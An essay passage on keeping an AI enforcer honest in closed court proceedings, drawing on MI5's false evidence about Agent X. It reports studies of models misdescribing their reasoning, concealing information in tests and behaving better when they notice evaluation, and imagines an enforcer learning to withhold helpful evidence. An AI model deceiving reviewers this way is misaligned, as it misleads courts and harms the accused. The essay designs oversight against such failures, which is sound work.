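MI5 commissioned an internal investigation and an outside review by Jonathan Jones, formerly the government's most senior lawyer. Both concluded that staff had made mistakes but had not deliberately misled anyone. Jones said the open version of his review was a fair and accurate account of the full, secret version, according to the BBC's *How MI5 piled falsehood on falsehood in the case of neo-Nazi spy*. The government at first opposed giving the court the secret version. After reading both versions, the judges ruled in July 2025 that the investigations had serious procedural flaws and that the court could not rely on their conclusions.

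The prime minister then ordered a new inquiry by John Goldring, IPCO's deputy commissioner, who reported in July 2026. LBC's *Britain’s top spy chief should face contempt proceedings* reports that he found Officer 2 had lied to colleagues and that "his lies formed the foundation of MI5's false account". Others at MI5 had known the truth. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Is MI5 Being Accused of Lying to the Courts*, the team that handled X tried to warn that the policy had been broken, but Officer 2's successor "effectively shut down" their attempt.

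Goldring also found that X's file contained evidence that should have led MI5 to look further, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). MI5's lawyers had assumed that everyone who contributed to the witness statements understood the duty of candour, so they hadn't explained it. Leveson had relied on that duty in his 2015 ruling, and by now he was the commissioner whose office MI5 had misled.

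Giving a court false evidence can be contempt, punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine. But on 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its officers would not be in the public interest, according to Cyprus Mail's *MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence, court rules* (2026). Police can still pass the case to prosecutors if they find enough evidence of a crime.

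Green, in *Spies and judges*, called the decision "remarkable and depressing". One of the court's reasons was that a fine would take money from fighting terrorism, and Green pointed out that courts fine water companies and charities despite similar objections. He thought the judges had a better argument when they said they couldn't adopt Goldring's findings, some of which were in dispute, without testing the evidence themselves.

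A court would find it even harder to punish an AI enforcer, which can't go to prison and would pay any fine with other people's money. The reviewing body could instead stop trusting the enforcer's evidence. British judges normally give great weight to the government's view of a security risk, but the High Court said in its 2025 ruling that this is justified only if courts have complete confidence in how officials prepare and present that view. If the AI enforcer hid evidence in one case, the reviewing body could refuse all closed evidence from the same system until independent experts had examined that system.

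This would give the enforcer's developers a strong reason to build a candid system. But violators could go unpunished in the meantime, so the reviewing body might hesitate to carry out the threat, much as the High Court declined to punish MI5.

### When one system does every job

MI5's false account had to get past informant handlers, lawyers, inspectors and special advocates. Some of them had the right answer or asked the right question, and their emails and drafts later helped investigators work out what had happened. If a single AI system detected the violation, brought the accusation, decided what to keep secret and wrote the gist, there might be no colleague to object and no drafts for investigators to examine.

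In other ways, an AI enforcer could be much more candid than MI5. In December 2025, almost four years after the BBC case began, investigators were still finding relevant material. The commissioner called this surprising in IPCO's *Agent X Progress update to The Rt. Hon. Lord Hermer KC*. For every appeal, an AI could search its whole archive and log each file it opened. The reviewing body could also test the system in a way it can't test a human witness, by saving a copy and running it again on the same evidence. It could then change one fact, such as the name of the firm, and see whether the accusation changed.

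A complete log of a large AI model's calculations may be no use to a judge, because it could contain billions of numbers without a reason that a person could follow. If the detector flagged a firm because of a faint combination of thousands of features in the firm's power readings, engineers might be unable to reconstruct the inference. The judge could ask the system to explain itself, but the explanation might not match how it reached its conclusion.

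Existing AI models can describe their own reasoning inaccurately. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

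Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a related problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to test questions and examined cases in which a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

A false explanation isn't necessarily a lie, since the model may not have an accurate picture of how it works. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested for something closer to deception. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model tasks that might tempt it to hide or distort relevant information, and it did so in 13% of the tests. Training meant to prevent this reduced the rate to 0.4%. But the models sometimes realised they were being tested and tended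 to behave better when they did, so the training's real effect may be smaller.

These experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and some of the tasks were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so we can't use the results to estimate how often a future enforcer would mislead a court. But they are a good reason not to treat a system's account of itself as evidence unless someone can check it another way.

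An enforcer could also learn to withhold evidence without anyone intending it. Suppose its developers train it on the results of past appeals and reward it when the reviewing body upholds a penalty and the detection method stays secret. A gist of the evidence that sounds fair but omits the detail the firm needs to contest the penalty would score well on both counts. The system would gradually write more gists like that, and investigators would find no record of anyone deciding to withhold evidence.

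Disclosure can also fail when the enforcer hides nothing. Suppose it uses the same model to detect training and to search its archive for evidence that might help the firm. If the model misclassifies the climate simulation as training, it may also label the old test a correct detection. The enforcer would then honestly report that it had found nothing helpful, and the error would recur in every case involving that climate model.

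### Deciding what is secret

The AI enforcer would need safeguards that don't depend on its candour. The safeguards below are proposals, though some have human precedents. The simplest is to let a separate body decide what must stay secret.

In the United States, someone whose request to declassify a government document is refused can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which is made up of officials from several departments. In most of the documents it has ruled on since the 1990s, the panel has released at least part of what the agency withheld. This suggests that agencies are poor judges of what they need to keep secret. It doesn't show that most secrets are unnecessary, because people presumably appeal against the refusals that look weakest.

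A separate body would probably have released much of the report in *Reynolds*, and it would also catch an AI that had learned to write unhelpful gists. The body could judge more fairly if the staff estimating the harm of disclosure didn't know which documents the firm wanted. They might receive the failed climate test mixed in with 20 other documents and rate how much each would help a violator. The judge could then weigh their rating against the firm's need.

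The body would have helped little in the Agent X case, because officials who know only what MI5 tells them can't correct a false account. It would also let more people know about the ripple in the power readings. Replacing its staff with a second AI system would reduce the risk of a leak, but if both systems came from the same underlying model, they might misjudge the same documents.

### Searching for what is missing

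A second AI system could search the enforcer's archive for evidence that helps the appellant. Its developers would reward it for finding such evidence, so it would have no reason to protect the accusation. The search would catch omissions like the failed climate test, and it might have found the warning signs in Agent X's file.

Comparing the two searches would also let the judge estimate roughly how many helpful documents both had missed. Suppose the enforcer finds 40 helpful documents, the second system finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second system has found 24 of the enforcer's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the helpful documents, there are about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are probably still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

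The estimate works only if the two systems make different mistakes. If both overlook every test involving a climate model, their lists will nearly match and the judge will wrongly conclude that almost nothing is missing. The second system should therefore come from different developers and use a different model.

The second system should also report directly to the judge and the special advocate. IPCO's inspectors had found the truth about Agent X, but MI5 saw their draft and persuaded them to change it. The AI enforcer should be able to respond to the second system's findings, but not to have them removed before the judge has read them.

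Neither system can find evidence that isn't in the archive. If MI5 had kept no trace of Officer 2's calls, a perfect search of its files would have found nothing.

### Random audits and planted cases

Human auditors could pick closed files at random and check them against sources outside the enforcer's control. They might ask the electricity company for its own readings or visit the site and talk to its engineers. In its 2025 judgment on Beth's case, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal called for unannounced inspections to test whether public bodies were telling the truth, according to the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment on MI5's false evidence* (2025).

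Audits are best at catching faults that affect many cases. If 5% of the enforcer's 20,000 closed files contained the same error, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one affected file, though the auditors would still have to notice the error. Most appellants will have no recording like De Simone's, so an audit may be the only way to discover such a fault.

Random sampling is a poor way to detect targeted abuse. If someone who controlled the enforcer had used it to fabricate evidence against three business rivals, a sample of 100 files would have only about a 1.5% chance of including any of their files. The auditors should also examine every case in which the enforcer's developers or backers stood to gain from the penalty.

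The reviewing body could test the enforcer's candour by planting innocent cases. Airports do something similar when their software adds fake weapons to X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. The reviewing body would secretly set up a small data centre and run a climate model that the detector was likely to flag. It would also make sure the enforcer's archive contained evidence of innocence, such as a genuine delivery record showing that half the chips arrived after the alleged run. If the enforcer accused the site but didn't disclose the record, the reviewing body would know something was wrong.

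Blind testing by a laboratory measures how often the detector is mistaken, but planted cases would show what the enforcer does with evidence of its mistakes. They would catch both deliberate concealment and honest misfiling of an old test. Planted cases would have to look ordinary, like the laboratory's test sites. That would be expensive, so the reviewing body could probably afford only a few each year.

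### Expiry dates for secrets

Loether could read the accident report in *Reynolds* because the Air Force had declassified it. Under American rules from 2009, officials must normally set a declassification date when they classify something, and most records with historical value become public automatically after 25 years unless an exception applies, for instance to protect an informant.

An AI enforcer could operate under much shorter secrecy periods. The reviewing body could release the power readings from one site a year or two after the case, if the readings don't reveal the detection technique. The separate body could review the technique every five years and extend its secrecy only if the enforcer showed that the technique still worked and that violators hadn't discovered it.

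Expiry exposes exaggerated claims of secrecy and may expose false evidence once outsiders can compare the file with what they know. It could also deter both, because the people who build and run the enforcer would expect somebody to read the file one day. But it comes too late to save the firm's business, and it achieves little if courts won't act on what it reveals, as the families in *Reynolds* discovered. Each release should therefore give the firm a right to reopen its case and claim compensation. If the firm has closed by then, that right should pass to its former owners, and its former employees should be able to claim for the jobs they lost.
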